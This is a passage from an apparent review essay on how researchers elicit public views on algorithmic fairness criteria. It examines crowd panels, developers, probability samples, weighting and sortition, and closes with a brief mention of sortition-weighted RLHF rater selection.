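A longer list would not necessarily solve the problem. Robertson and Salehi argue that ranking a fixed set of options hides objections to all of them. Their example is San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as efficiently as possible. Families could choose among 72 elementary schools, but a distant school was of little use to a parent with no car if no school bus went there. An advisory council of African American parents wanted the district to create good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children would not have to go elsewhere. No ranking of the existing schools could express that request, and if a family who shared it put a distant school first, the algorithm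 would treat that school as the one they wanted.

The rankings also depended on who had time to visit schools and on what other parents recommended. Schools remained segregated, and the school board voted in 2018 to redesign the system. Robertson and Salehi add that segregation would have persisted even if every child had received their first choice.

The same argument applies to the lender. An applicant who picks equalized odds over demographic parity may object to automated scoring itself, or to the use of past repayment records, and the answer will not show it. Robertson and Salehi still think ranking can help build trust when participants have similar power and resources. Fixed options also make answers easy to compare, whereas someone has to interpret an open answer before a developer can use it.

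### Criteria that people write themselves

Two studies by overlapping teams let people describe their own fairness criteria as well as choose from a list. Both used a credit-rating model and recruited people with no training in AI, largely through university channels and social media. In *I think this is fair*, 26 participants chose the personal traits that mattered to them and then a criterion for each, for a total of 128 trait-criterion pairs. In 28 of these, they described a criterion of their own, usually by combining existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity on its own for any trait.

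Participants also worried about traits that fairness audits usually ignore. Fifteen of the 26 wanted to check the model for discrimination based on whether an applicant had a registered telephone.

Even this study left four of its 30 recruits out of the analysis because they understood fairness differently. These four wanted the lender to judge people on their ability to repay, and they cared about what information the model used, not about comparing its results across groups. Leaving them out is defensible in a study of outcomes, but it removed more than a tenth of the panel for holding a view that the study was not designed to record.

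The follow-up, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, let its 18 participants express such views. They first said in their own words what fairness meant to them. They then turned their ideas into a total of 47 measurable criteria, with help from a software tool and a researcher.

| Type of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| One existing outcome criterion | 15 | 8 |
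| Several existing outcome criteria combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new outcome criterion | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about what information the model uses, or how heavily | 18 | 12 |

The last type matters most for elicitation. Two-thirds of participants wrote at least one rule about the model's inputs, such as excluding gender or giving credit history the most weight. A method that infers preferences only from error rates or approval rates cannot detect these views.

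Demographic parity also reappeared. One participant wanted men and women to be rated creditworthy equally often and also wanted each person's rating to stay the same if only their gender changed. Someone who rejects demographic parity as a complete account of fairness may still want it as part of one.

The researchers showed these participants eight existing criteria before they wrote their own, and reminded them that these were only examples. Three of the six "new" outcome criteria relied on the false negative rate, which experts already use. The studies show that ready-made lists leave out things people care about, but with 18 and 26 participants, they are too small to measure how common each view is among the public.

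### When the vote has consequences

In most of these studies, participants had nothing to lose by answering carelessly. Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, proposed an experiment to test whether real consequences change people's answers. They planned to pay 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe handwritten lines and then have them vote on how to divide bonuses. Paying groups equally overall resembles demographic parity, and paying people equally for the same work, whatever their group, resembles equalized odds.

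Half the workers would vote hypothetically. The other half would know that one of their votes, picked at random, would determine real bonuses. Half of each group would also see how each scheme distributes the money, making four groups of 250. The researchers would use the groups without this information to learn how hypothetical votes relate to real ones, then check whether the same relationship predicted real votes in the groups that had it. If it did, researchers could use cheaper hypothetical surveys instead of votes that determine real bonuses.

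The researchers appear never to have published results. Google, where they worked, lists only the workshop paper by Peng and colleagues that describes the plan.

Results would have been useful but hard to interpret. A fast worker may vote for payment by output because it seems fair or because it pays fast workers more, and real money strengthens both motives. *I think this is fair* treats personal stakes as a source of distortion. Participants were not told how the model would rate them, because earlier research had found that people judge a system to be fairer when it favours them. Whether a personal stake reveals people's values or distorts them depends partly on whether an applicant's own interest should count, which no experiment can settle.

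### What improves the answers

Thorough explanation probably helps people understand fairness criteria. In the study where people wrote their own criteria, sessions lasted about 95 minutes, and participants then averaged 89% on a ten-question multiple-choice test. The study had no earlier test or comparison group, so some of them may have understood the ideas from the start. By contrast, Verheyden and colleagues' participants had a nine-minute tutorial and about 17 minutes with the tool, and their scores barely rose. Explaining a criterion is different from explaining a particular decision. Brookings' *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) found it unclear whether explaining a decision affects how people view the algorithm.

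Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short quizzes into fairness tools and offering more explanation when people get answers wrong, though they have not yet tested this. They also suggest giving more weight to participants who understand the measures. Saha and colleagues found that education predicts understanding, so this weighting would probably shift influence towards graduates.

Asking people for their reasons exposes misunderstanding better than asking how confident they are. In Saha and colleagues' second study, participants who could correctly explain the rule in their own words averaged 83% on the test, while every other group averaged below 60%. *I think this is fair* had people think aloud, which revealed that four participants had a different idea of fairness. But those sessions took nearly two hours each, with a researcher present. At that rate, interviewing the 1,800 people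 in Saxena and colleagues' larger survey would take about 3,300 hours.

Repeating a question can show whether an answer is stable. In *I think this is fair*, participants ranked the traits they wanted to protect and could revise the ranking after choosing criteria. Ten of the 26 revised it, mostly by moving a single trait. The small changes are reassuring, but participants may have made them because they had learned something or because they were unsure. A consistent answer can also rest on a misunderstanding, as when someone misreads a chart the same way each time.

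Guidance goes further than explanation, because it tells people which considerations to think about before they choose. Kandul and colleagues tested it on 109 science and engineering students in Zurich. In their scenario, an employment agency uses predictions to decide which job seekers receive coaching. The unguided students simply picked one of four criteria. The guided students answered two questions, which together determined their criterion:

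1. Who benefits: everyone who is coached, only those who are coached and then find a job, or everyone whose outcome the model predicts correctly?
2. Should the agency compare benefits across all job seekers, or only across those who would find a job after coaching?

The paper's figures imply the following choices. The last column shows what to expect if guided students had answered at random.

| Criterion: equal across groups | Unguided | Guided | Guided, at random |
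|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Share coached (demographic parity) | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| True positive rate | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Share coached who then find a job, out of all job seekers | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Guidance clearly changed which criteria people chose, even though the scenario and the kind of participant stayed the same. Kandul and colleagues conclude that it helped people make more informed choices, but the evidence for this is weak. Anyone who chose the second answer to question 2 ended up with equal true positive rates, whatever they had answered to question 1, so random answers would lead there half the time. The guided choices did not differ significantly from the pattern random answers would produce. The students may have been indifferent, or they may have held firm views that happened to divide this way. The researchers emphasise that more students chose the last criterion,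 which they consider the best fit for the scenario. They report the increase as statistically significant, but a rise from 4 to 10 could easily be chance. They also did not test whether guided students understood the criteria better, so the experiment does not show that guidance made their choices more informed.

Steering people toward a criterion matters because the choice can change how fair the same system looks to them. All the students judged the same set of coaching decisions. The model was 77% accurate for white job seekers and 72% accurate for Black ones, a gap of five points. On the last criterion in the table, the gap was 23 points. Students calculated the gap for the criterion they had chosen and then rated the fairness of the decisions. Those who had chosen accuracy gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7, and those who had chosen the last criterion gave 2.5. Kandul and colleagues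 attribute the difference in ratings to the size of the gap, not to the criterion. They warn that someone could use guidance to manipulate people's preferences. For example, an agency could make its system seem fairer, without changing any decisions, by encouraging people to compare accuracy.

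## Do crowd workers and developers judge fairness as other people do?

Crowd workers, developers and the wider US public lean the same way on most questions researchers have asked them. They differ most over how much accuracy a system should give up for fairness, which is close to the question a lender faces when choosing a fairness criterion.

### A direct comparison

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed three groups of Americans about 12 values that an AI system might serve, such as safety, privacy and fairness. The survey firm Qualtrics supplied 743 people chosen to match the US census on gender, age, race, region and household income. The platform Clickworker supplied 755 crowd workers. The third group was 175 developers, people who said their work related to AI, and 156 of them had answered an open call on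 Twitter.

The researchers dropped everyone who failed more than one attention check, which left samples of 516, 607 and 140 people. The census-matched sample lost 31% of its members and the other two lost about 20%, so it may have matched the census less well afterward. Developers who volunteer for a survey about values may also care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

Participants first picked the five values they considered most important. In the public sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowd workers picked accountability less often but otherwise chose much as the public did. Developers spread their choices more widely. They picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public, and safety and performance less often.

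Participants then rated how important seven of the values were in particular settings, such as a bank predicting whether applicants will repay loans. The table shows how far each group's ratings differed from the public's after the researchers allowed for traits such as gender, race, age, education and politics. The scale appears to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the five-point question is 0.25. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

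| Value | Crowd workers | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | +0.005 | −0.08* |
| Safety | −0.02 | −0.057* |
| Performance | +0.002 | −0.052 |
| Accountability | −0.05* | −0.10* |
| Fairness | −0.06* | −0.057* |
| Transparency | −0.032* | −0.09* |
| Autonomy | −0.041* | +0.005 |

Developers rated most values, including fairness, as less important than the public did. They still picked fairness more often, which is possible because picking five values forces people to rank them and rating does not. Crowd workers rated safety, privacy and performance much as the public did, which fits Jakesch and colleagues' conclusion that crowd workers resemble the public. But they rated fairness lower than the public did, by about as much as developers did. The gap is only a quarter of a step on the rating scale, but fairness is what crowdsourced fairness studies set out to measure.

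In the last task, participants chose between conflicting values. All three groups put safety before autonomy and transparency, and privacy before performance and fairness. The groups differed significantly on only one of the five conflicts, which was whether a system should treat people equally even if that made its predictions less accurate. The public split almost evenly on that question.

Jakesch and colleagues report conflicting results on whether crowd workers were more or less likely than the public to prioritise performance over fairness. They write that crowd workers were less likely to, but their regression table gives crowd workers a coefficient of +0.152, where a positive number means a preference for performance. Two other rows confirm this reading of the sign. The medical setting, where most people put performance first, has a positive coefficient, and liberal politics, which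 went with choosing fairness, has a negative one. The table is probably right, because crowd workers also rated fairness lower than the public did and performance about the same. The developers' coefficient was −0.091, a lean towards fairness that was not statistically significant.

The setting affected answers more than the group did. Changing the setting from the bank to a medical clinic shifted answers towards performance by 0.378, more than twice the gap between crowd workers and the public. Setting, group and personal traits together explained only 8% of the variation in answers, so people in the same group with similar traits disagreed a great deal even about the same setting.

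The survey also defined fairness for participants as treating all people equally and working equally well regardless of race, gender, sexual orientation or ability. This definition is closer to equal accuracy than to demographic parity. The results measure how much people value one broad idea of fairness, not which criterion they would choose.

### Politics, education and experience

Politics explains part of the gap between developers and the public. In the same survey, liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness before performance. They made up 52% of the developers but 26% of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference in how developers evaluated fairness. Women and black respondents rated most values as more important than others did but were less common among the developers, which accounts for about 15% of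 the developers' lower ratings. Hiring a more varied workforce would therefore probably narrow the gap but not close it.

Contrary to expectations, people who reported experiencing discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness before performance, and neither were people unfamiliar with machine learning. The survey does little to explain why. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of AI practitioners, also criticizes the survey's format for recording people's priorities but little of the reasoning behind them.

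Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied why people disagree about which facts an algorithm that advises on bail can fairly use. They asked 329 people on Prolific to rate, from 1 to 7, how fair it would be to use each of eight facts about a defendant. The average rating rose by 0.24 with each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point in all. For juvenile criminal records, the difference between the most liberal and most conservative groups was about a point and a half.

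Liberals and conservatives nevertheless ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order. Both considered the current charge fairer to use than juvenile records, and race and gender the least fair. A panel with the wrong political balance would therefore probably still produce the right ranking, though its ratings would be somewhat off. This panel was 51% liberal and 25% conservative, compared with 33% and 29% of the US public. At 0.24 points per step, that imbalance would lower the average rating by less than a tenth of a point.

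Age, education, gender and race showed little or no consistent link with the ratings. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite a similar result from Albach and Wright, who tested 4,536 possible relationships between demographic traits and fairness judgements across six kinds of decision and found 21 significant.

Attending a bail hearing was associated with different ratings. The 48 or so people who had attended one rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. Serving on a jury or working in law had no such association. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers estimated 80 relationships in that analysis, so about four would look significant by chance, and because people attend bail hearings as relatives or lawyers as well as defendants. But if the difference is real, a representative panel would do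 little to reveal it. Even in this sample, for which the researchers had sought out people who had been to prison, fewer than 15% had attended a hearing, and their lower ratings moved the average by only about 0.12 points.

People also apply different standards to different decisions. In Hannan, Chen and Joseph's *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021), 747 Mechanical Turk workers repeatedly chose which of two imaginary people should receive a service, or lose one. They considered a person's upbringing relevant to affordable housing but not to COVID medication. They chose older people over younger people more often for palliative care, but less often for life-saving treatment. Democrats gave upbringing more weight than others did, and also favoured fellow Democrats.

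Recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would not have removed racial bias, because both groups shared it. Respondents of all affiliations almost always ignored race when the description mentioned it, but Hannan and colleagues found that racial bias still entered their choices indirectly, through inequalities in the criminal justice system. This happened for every service and every wording of the question.

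### Choosing the algorithm or facing its decision

Similar people may judge an algorithm differently depending on whether they choose it or are subject to its decisions. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, tested this by offering Mechanical Turk workers a small job labelling dog pictures by breed. They asked 114 "selectors" to recommend an algorithm for deciding whom to hire, and told 1,404 "workers" that one of the algorithms had decided whether to hire them. Some participants saw small differences in accuracy between the algorithms, and others saw large ones.

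| Algorithm | Information used | Accuracy, small differences | Accuracy, large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skill at labelling images | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | Skill, eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | Skill, eyesight, age, and parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The algorithms did not actually exist. Hiring was random, so any difference between hired and rejected workers came from the decision, not their ability. The researchers explained the deception afterwards.

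Selectors each compared two algorithms. They overwhelmingly chose the more accurate one and generally called it fairer too, even when it used parents' income. Workers who got the job hardly cared which algorithm had picked them. Rejected workers who saw the accuracy figures preferred algorithms 2 and 3 to algorithm 1, but showed no clear preference between 2 and 3.

Rejected workers who did not see the accuracy figures expressed no significant preference, but their behaviour differed by algorithm. Each worker could share a $1 bonus with the selector who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Fewer rejected workers shared anything when they believed algorithm 3 had rejected them, and more did when they believed algorithm 2 had. Estornell and colleagues infer that selectors take higher accuracy as proof that a piece of information is relevant, while workers also want to understand how it relates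 to the task. The connection to labelling pictures is obvious for eyesight but not for a parent's job.

Hired and rejected workers were almost equally likely to share the bonus, and in some cases having an unfavourable trait, such as poor eyesight, affected a worker's attitude more than the hiring decision did. These results qualify Wang, Harper and Zhu's (2020) finding that people judge a system to be fairer when it favours them.

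Because selectors and workers came from the same platform, the difference between them probably reflects their roles more than their backgrounds. The questions may also have contributed, since selectors compared two algorithms and each worker dealt with only one. Still, better recruitment can't remove a difference caused by roles. A lender could ask a perfectly representative panel to choose between two credit models and get the selectors' answer, while applicants refused a loan partly because of their parents' income might give a different one.

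### What trained models learn from annotators

Companies increasingly train models to predict human judgements because they cannot ask people about every case. Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, studied what happens to disagreement in that process. They recruited 1,000 annotators, half from Mechanical Turk and half from Prolific, to judge 1,500 pairs of online comments. The comments in each pair said much the same thing, often something offensive, about different groups, such as women and men. Annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

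The results are odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by those of a comparison group. Here, a ratio below 1 means that the group accepted different treatment of the two comments less often than the comparison group did, and so wanted equal treatment more often. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if the comparison group accepted different treatment 40% of the time.

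| Annotators | Compared with | Odds ratio | Would accept different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 36% |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 35% |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 42% |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree or more | 0.79 | 34% |
| No high school education | Bachelor's degree or more | 0.56 | 27% |

Lerner and colleagues write that younger annotators wanted equal treatment more often, but the ratio of 0.85 means that older annotators did. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity made no significant difference to personal opinions.

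Education matters most for judging crowd panels, because crowd workers tend to be better educated than the public. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' sample, 61% had a degree, compared with 30% of the population. If better-educated people who don't do paid tasks online are also less likely to want such comments treated equally, a typical crowd panel would understate the public's demand for equal treatment. The subject of the comments had an effect of similar size. Annotators' odds of accepting different treatment were 0.68 times as high when a pair differed by gender as when it differed by race.

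Lerner and colleagues then trained separate models on the answers of different groups, such as men and women or younger and older annotators. They used the annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, because the older data they needed contained few personal opinions. They measured each model's balanced accuracy, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Model trained on | Tested on one group | Tested on the other |
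|---|---|---|
| Annotators under 38 | Under 38: 60.5% | 38 or over: 62.9% |
| Annotators 38 or over | Under 38: 55.0% | 38 or over: 59.1% |
| Non-White annotators | Non-White: 55.6% | White: 58.1% |
| White annotators | Non-White: 58.4% | White: 66.5% |

Models differed significantly depending on the gender, race and age of the annotators they were trained on. But training a model on one group's annotations did not reliably make it the best at predicting that group's annotations. For example, the model trained on younger annotators predicted older annotators better than the model trained on older annotators did. Every reported model was worse at predicting non-White annotators than White ones, and worse at predicting younger annotators than older ones. The researchers could not explain this, though differences in the amount of data and in how much members of each group disagreed with one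 another may have contributed.

Adding members of a group to a panel therefore does not guarantee that a model trained on the panel will reflect their views, although giving each group's model an equal vote improved predictions for several groups. The scores are low enough that any of these models would often be wrong about an individual annotator.

Asking annotators to guess the public's view can't replace asking the public, because most people seem to assume that the average American thinks as they do. The share of guesses that matched the annotators' own opinions ranged from 73% for LGBTQ+ annotators to 90% for those over 67.

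### Agreement on equal treatment, disagreement on redress

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) found a sharper boundary between what people agree and disagree on. They recruited 1,193 Americans through Prolific. About half read about an algorithm that recommended job applicants for interview, and the others read about one that recommended defendants for release on bail. "Fair" versions of the algorithm treated similar people alike whatever their group, "affirmative" versions favoured historically marginalised groups, and "discriminatory" versions favoured historically privileged ones. Participants did not see these labels. A further version did not specify how the algorithm treated groups.

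Participants of all political views, races and genders approved of the fair algorithm and condemned the discriminatory one, but they disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported it more. In bail decisions, politics made no significant difference, but non-White participants considered the affirmative algorithm fairer than White participants did. Telling people that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust did not change their ratings of any algorithm.

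Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people, and in the bail study White participants were less likely to name racial minorities. So two people can agree that an algorithm may favour people whom society has held back, but disagree about who those people are.

Ratings differed much less between groups than between algorithms. The kind of algorithm explained between 14% and 24% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings, while its interaction with politics or race explained 2% or 3%. A crowd panel would therefore be quite good evidence that people reject an algorithm that favours the privileged, but poor evidence about whether they would accept a lower credit threshold for a disadvantaged group, because that answer depends on the panel's politics or race.

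### Who counts as a developer or a crowd worker?

Crowd workers and developers are overlapping groups. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, the job-matching study that sorted participants into five clusters, recruited all 837 of them from Mechanical Turk, yet 94.8% said they had developed at least one machine-learning model. Either this was a very unusual crowd panel or many people exaggerated their experience. The panel was also 89% White and 67% male, and everyone in it had a job, although the study was about a system that evaluates job seekers.

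The two clusters with no particular preference for fairness measures contained 745 people, or 89% of the panel. The other three clusters had 41, 29 and 22 people. In the cluster of 41, 56% had programmed for more than five years, compared with 35% of the whole panel. Its members favoured models that predicted success for highly qualified applicants. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* suggests that skilled people may prefer hiring to depend on skill, which is plausible but hard to establish from 41 people. The method estimated seven preferences from only 20 choices per person, and several of the measures overlap, so some of the apparent indifference to fairness may be noise.

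Developers also disagree about what fairness means. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners in Asia, Africa, Europe and the Americas. Twelve defined fairness by the quality of the data, ten defined it by how the model behaves, and four treated it as an ethical and operational matter. A developer who thinks of fairness as good data may see no need to choose between equalized odds and demographic parity.

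A newer comparison uses a better sample of the public but covers broader questions. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults, drawn from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and a separate survey of AI experts. Among the public, 31% of men and 18% of women expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 81% of male experts and 64% of female experts. Yet Pew lists concern about bias in AI among the areas where the two groups agree. Enthusiasm for AI seems to be a poor guide to whether someone worries about its fairness, but neither result shows which fairness criterion either group would choose.

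### Outside the United States

Most of this evidence is American. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, a Dutch survey by Araujo and colleagues found that age, gender and education did not predict how fair people considered automated decisions, but that people with relevant technical knowledge tended to judge them fairer. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports the same tendency among people who know about programming, AI or algorithms. If this pattern holds generally, developers may be slower than the public to notice unfairness in an automated system, however much they value fairness.

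A panel of US crowd workers is weak evidence about what applicants to a bank in Kenya or India would consider fair, however closely it matches the US census, because values can also differ between countries. The Moral Machine experiment found substantial differences between cultures in how people wanted self-driving cars to behave. Jakesch and colleagues expect that asking people outside the West about AI values would show even starker disagreement than they found among Americans, but they did not test this.

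### When a convenience sample will do

A skewed panel is most likely to mislead when public opinion is close to evenly split. Jakesch and colleagues' estimate implies that liberals are roughly 15.5 percentage points more likely than everyone else to put fairness before performance. If that difference held for Srivastava and colleagues' crowd panel, which was 74% liberal compared with 33% of the public, the extra liberals would raise the share choosing fairness by about six points. That would turn an even split into an apparent majority of 56% to 44%, but it would not change which side had the majority if three-quarters of the public agreed.

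Crowd workers are therefore a tolerable stand-in for the US public when opinion is lopsided and the groups are known to lean the same way. They can show that people put privacy before accuracy, or think it fairer to use a defendant's current charge than the defendant's race. They can also be used to check whether a question is confusing before a better panel answers it. Developers who relied on their own judgement would probably get such rankings right too, but they might underestimate how much the public cares about accountability and transparency.

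Neither crowd workers nor developers are a safe guide to how much accuracy to sacrifice for equality, or to whether a system should favour disadvantaged groups. The public is divided on these questions, and a panel's answer can change with its members' politics, race or education. Weighting the responses can correct for only part of this effect.

A convenience sample is hardest to justify when the target population is the people the system judges. Someone refused bail or a loan differs from the people in such a sample in position as well as background, and the hiring experiment suggests that position affects judgement even among people from the same platform. A lender that wants to know how refused applicants see its model has to ask some of them.

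## How can a more representative panel be recruited or approximated?

Organisers who want a more representative panel can pay to recruit different people, or use statistics to correct the answers of the people they already have. Correction is cheaper, but it depends more on guesses about the people who are missing.

### Probability sampling

Most US probability panels start from a list of home addresses or telephone numbers that covers most of the population. The survey organisation draws some at random, invites people to join, and sends those who agree a series of surveys, mostly online. Opt-in panels recruit volunteers through advertisements and reward websites, and crowd work platforms recruit in much the same way.

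For *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Pew Research Center surveyed 29,937 adults from three probability panels and three opt-in suppliers in summer 2021. It weighted the results and compared them with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records, such as the share of adults who receive food stamps. The table shows the average error in percentage points, with a range where Pew reported several groups together.

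| Group | Probability panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Aged 65 or over | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.6 |
| White | 1.7 to 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Black | 3.6 to 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Hispanic | 3.6 to 3.8 | 10.8 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 3.6 to 3.8 | 11.2 |

An error of 5.8 points could easily reverse the result on a closely divided question, such as whether to put equal treatment before accuracy.

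The gap between probability and opt-in panels varies from place to place. Vehovar and Čehovin (2026), in *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*, compared one Slovenian panel of each kind with traditional surveys that had response rates above 50%. They measured relative bias, which is the error divided by the benchmark, so an estimate of 7% for a true figure of 5% is off by 40%. The median was 14% for the probability panel and 16% for the opt-in panel. By the same measure, Pew's figures are 12% and 29%. Members of both Slovenian panels were less trusting and more left-leaning than people in the traditional surveys, and these differences were larger for the opt-in panel. That could matter for fairness judgements, which vary with politics.

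Probability panels also have a serious weakness, because few people join them. In a February 2026 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 87% of sampled panel members responded, but the response rate was 3% after accounting for people who had declined to join or had dropped out. Pew knows each address's chance of being invited but not each person's chance of accepting, so it must assume that, after weighting, the few who take part resemble everyone else. That assumption isn't entirely correct. All three probability panels in the 2021 test overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, probably because politically engaged people are more willing to join.

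*Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) combines 44 studies from 12 countries and reports an average relative bias of 23%, with larger errors on sensitive topics. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) concludes that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which conducts both probability and opt-in surveys. They are right that random recruitment guarantees little, but in Pew's test even the worst probability panel had a smaller average error (3.0 points) than the best opt-in sample (5.0 points). That difference is worth paying for a probability panel when the result of a US question may be close.

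Surveying a panel can be expensive. QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026) reports that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Saxena and colleagues paid 1,800 crowd workers a total of $360 for a much shorter task.

### Quota samples

In a quota sample, the organiser sets a target for each category, such as 290 conservatives in a panel of 1,000, and accepts volunteers until every target is met. Jakesch et al. and Grgić-Hlača et al. bought samples of this general kind from survey firms to match US figures. These samples cost less than random recruitment but more than an unrestricted crowd panel, because the firm must keep looking for people in the scarce categories.

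Filling quotas with volunteers assumes that the volunteers in each category think like the people in it who did not volunteer. Separate quotas for each trait also do not control how traits are combined. A panel with quotas of 50% women and 50% people under 40 could consist entirely of younger women and older men.

### Weighting a convenience sample

Weighting can be done after the survey is over and costs almost nothing. For example, it could adjust for the political skew of the crowd panel that Srivastava and colleagues used, which was 74% liberal and 19% conservative, while the US public was 33% liberal and 29% conservative. For crime prediction, demographic parity was the best-fitting criterion for 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives. The calculation below assumes that the 100 people in that scenario had the reported political shares, and leaves out everyone who was neither liberal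 nor conservative.

| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| People in the panel | 74 | 19 |
| Share of the 93 | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| Share of the same two groups in the public | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Weight (public share ÷ panel share) | 0.67 | 2.29 |
| Matched to demographic parity | 80% | 74% |

unweighted result = (74 × 80% + 19 × 74%) / 93 = 78.8%

weighted result = 53.2% × 80% + 46.8% × 74% = 77.2%

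Weighting barely changes the result because the two groups nearly agreed. If only 40% of the conservatives had matched demographic parity, weighting would have lowered the result from 71.8% to 61.3%.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, since it relies more heavily on a few people. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 93² / (74 × 0.67² + 19 × 2.29²) ≈ 65

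The 93 weighted respondents provide about as much information as 65 unweighted ones. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would grow from about 8 points to 10, which is more than the 1.6 points that weighting corrected. Even those margins are optimistic. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that reporting a margin of sampling error for a self-selected sample is misleading.

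The remaining seven participants are a bigger problem. They would have to stand for the 38% of the public who are neither liberal nor conservative, so one different answer among them would change the overall result by 5.4 points. With that weighting, the whole panel would have an effective size of only 38. Even if the panel's liberals and conservatives were perfectly typical, the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 86%, depending on what that 38% of the public thinks.

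With several traits, organisers usually adjust the weights to match one trait at a time and repeat the cycle until all match. But Langer lists eight studies to support the conclusion that statistical adjustments do not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Matching a panel to the population on more traits at once soon leaves some categories nearly empty. For example, two genders, four age bands, three levels of education and three political leanings make 72 combinations, and a panel of 500 people might have nobody in some of them. Multilevel regression with poststratification addresses this problem.

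The first step is a regression that predicts the answer for each combination from its traits. Where there are few respondents, the estimate relies mostly on what the model has learned from similar people. A simplified version is

estimate for a combination = (n × observed share + m × predicted share) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of respondents with that combination of traits, and the data determine m, which is larger when traits predict answers well. Suppose all five respondents who are older conservative women without degrees prefer equalized odds, and the model predicts 50% for people like them. If m is 20, the estimate is (5 × 100% + 20 × 50%) / 25, or 60%. If 200 such women all gave that answer, the estimate would be about 95%.

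The second step, poststratification, averages the estimates, weighting each by the number of people in the population with that combination.

The method needs no extra respondents, but it needs a statistician and population counts for every combination of traits. The US census does not cover politics, so the organiser would have to estimate those counts from another survey. The method also assumes that the views of small groups are close to what their traits would predict. If the five women hold an unusual view, the model treats much of it as chance. The method is therefore better for estimating the overall result than for finding out what a small minority wants.

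### Sortition

Organisers of a citizens' assembly typically send invitations to people at random, ask volunteers for details such as age and education, and choose the members by a lottery that must satisfy quotas. This method suits a panel that must be small enough to meet and talk. The discussion is a separate stage with its own effects. An assembly costs more per person than a survey because members give up days instead of minutes.

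Quotas can give volunteers unequal chances in the lottery. Suppose a panel of two must have one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one aged 40 or over. The volunteers are four younger men, four older women, one older man and one younger woman. There are 17 possible panels: any of the 16 pairs of a younger man and an older woman, or the older man with the younger woman. If the organiser picks one of the 17 at random, the older man has a 6% chance of serving and each younger man has a 24% chance.

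In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) developed LEXIMIN, a fairer procedure for choosing a panel. Among all possible lotteries over panels that meet the quotas, it finds the one that makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. In this example, it gives the pair of the older man and the younger woman a 20% chance and divides the other 80% equally among the 16 remaining pairs, so everyone has a 20% chance of serving.

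Volunteers cannot always have equal chances of being selected. If a panel of four needs two people without degrees and only two have volunteered, both are certain to serve. Whether or not chances are equal, the procedure is fair only among volunteers. It doesn't show whether the two without degrees resemble the many people who did not reply.

### Training a language model on a sortition panel

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied this lottery to the people whose judgements train language models. In such training, raters compare several answers to a prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely. The study's raters came from PRISM, a public dataset that records their preferences and personal traits.

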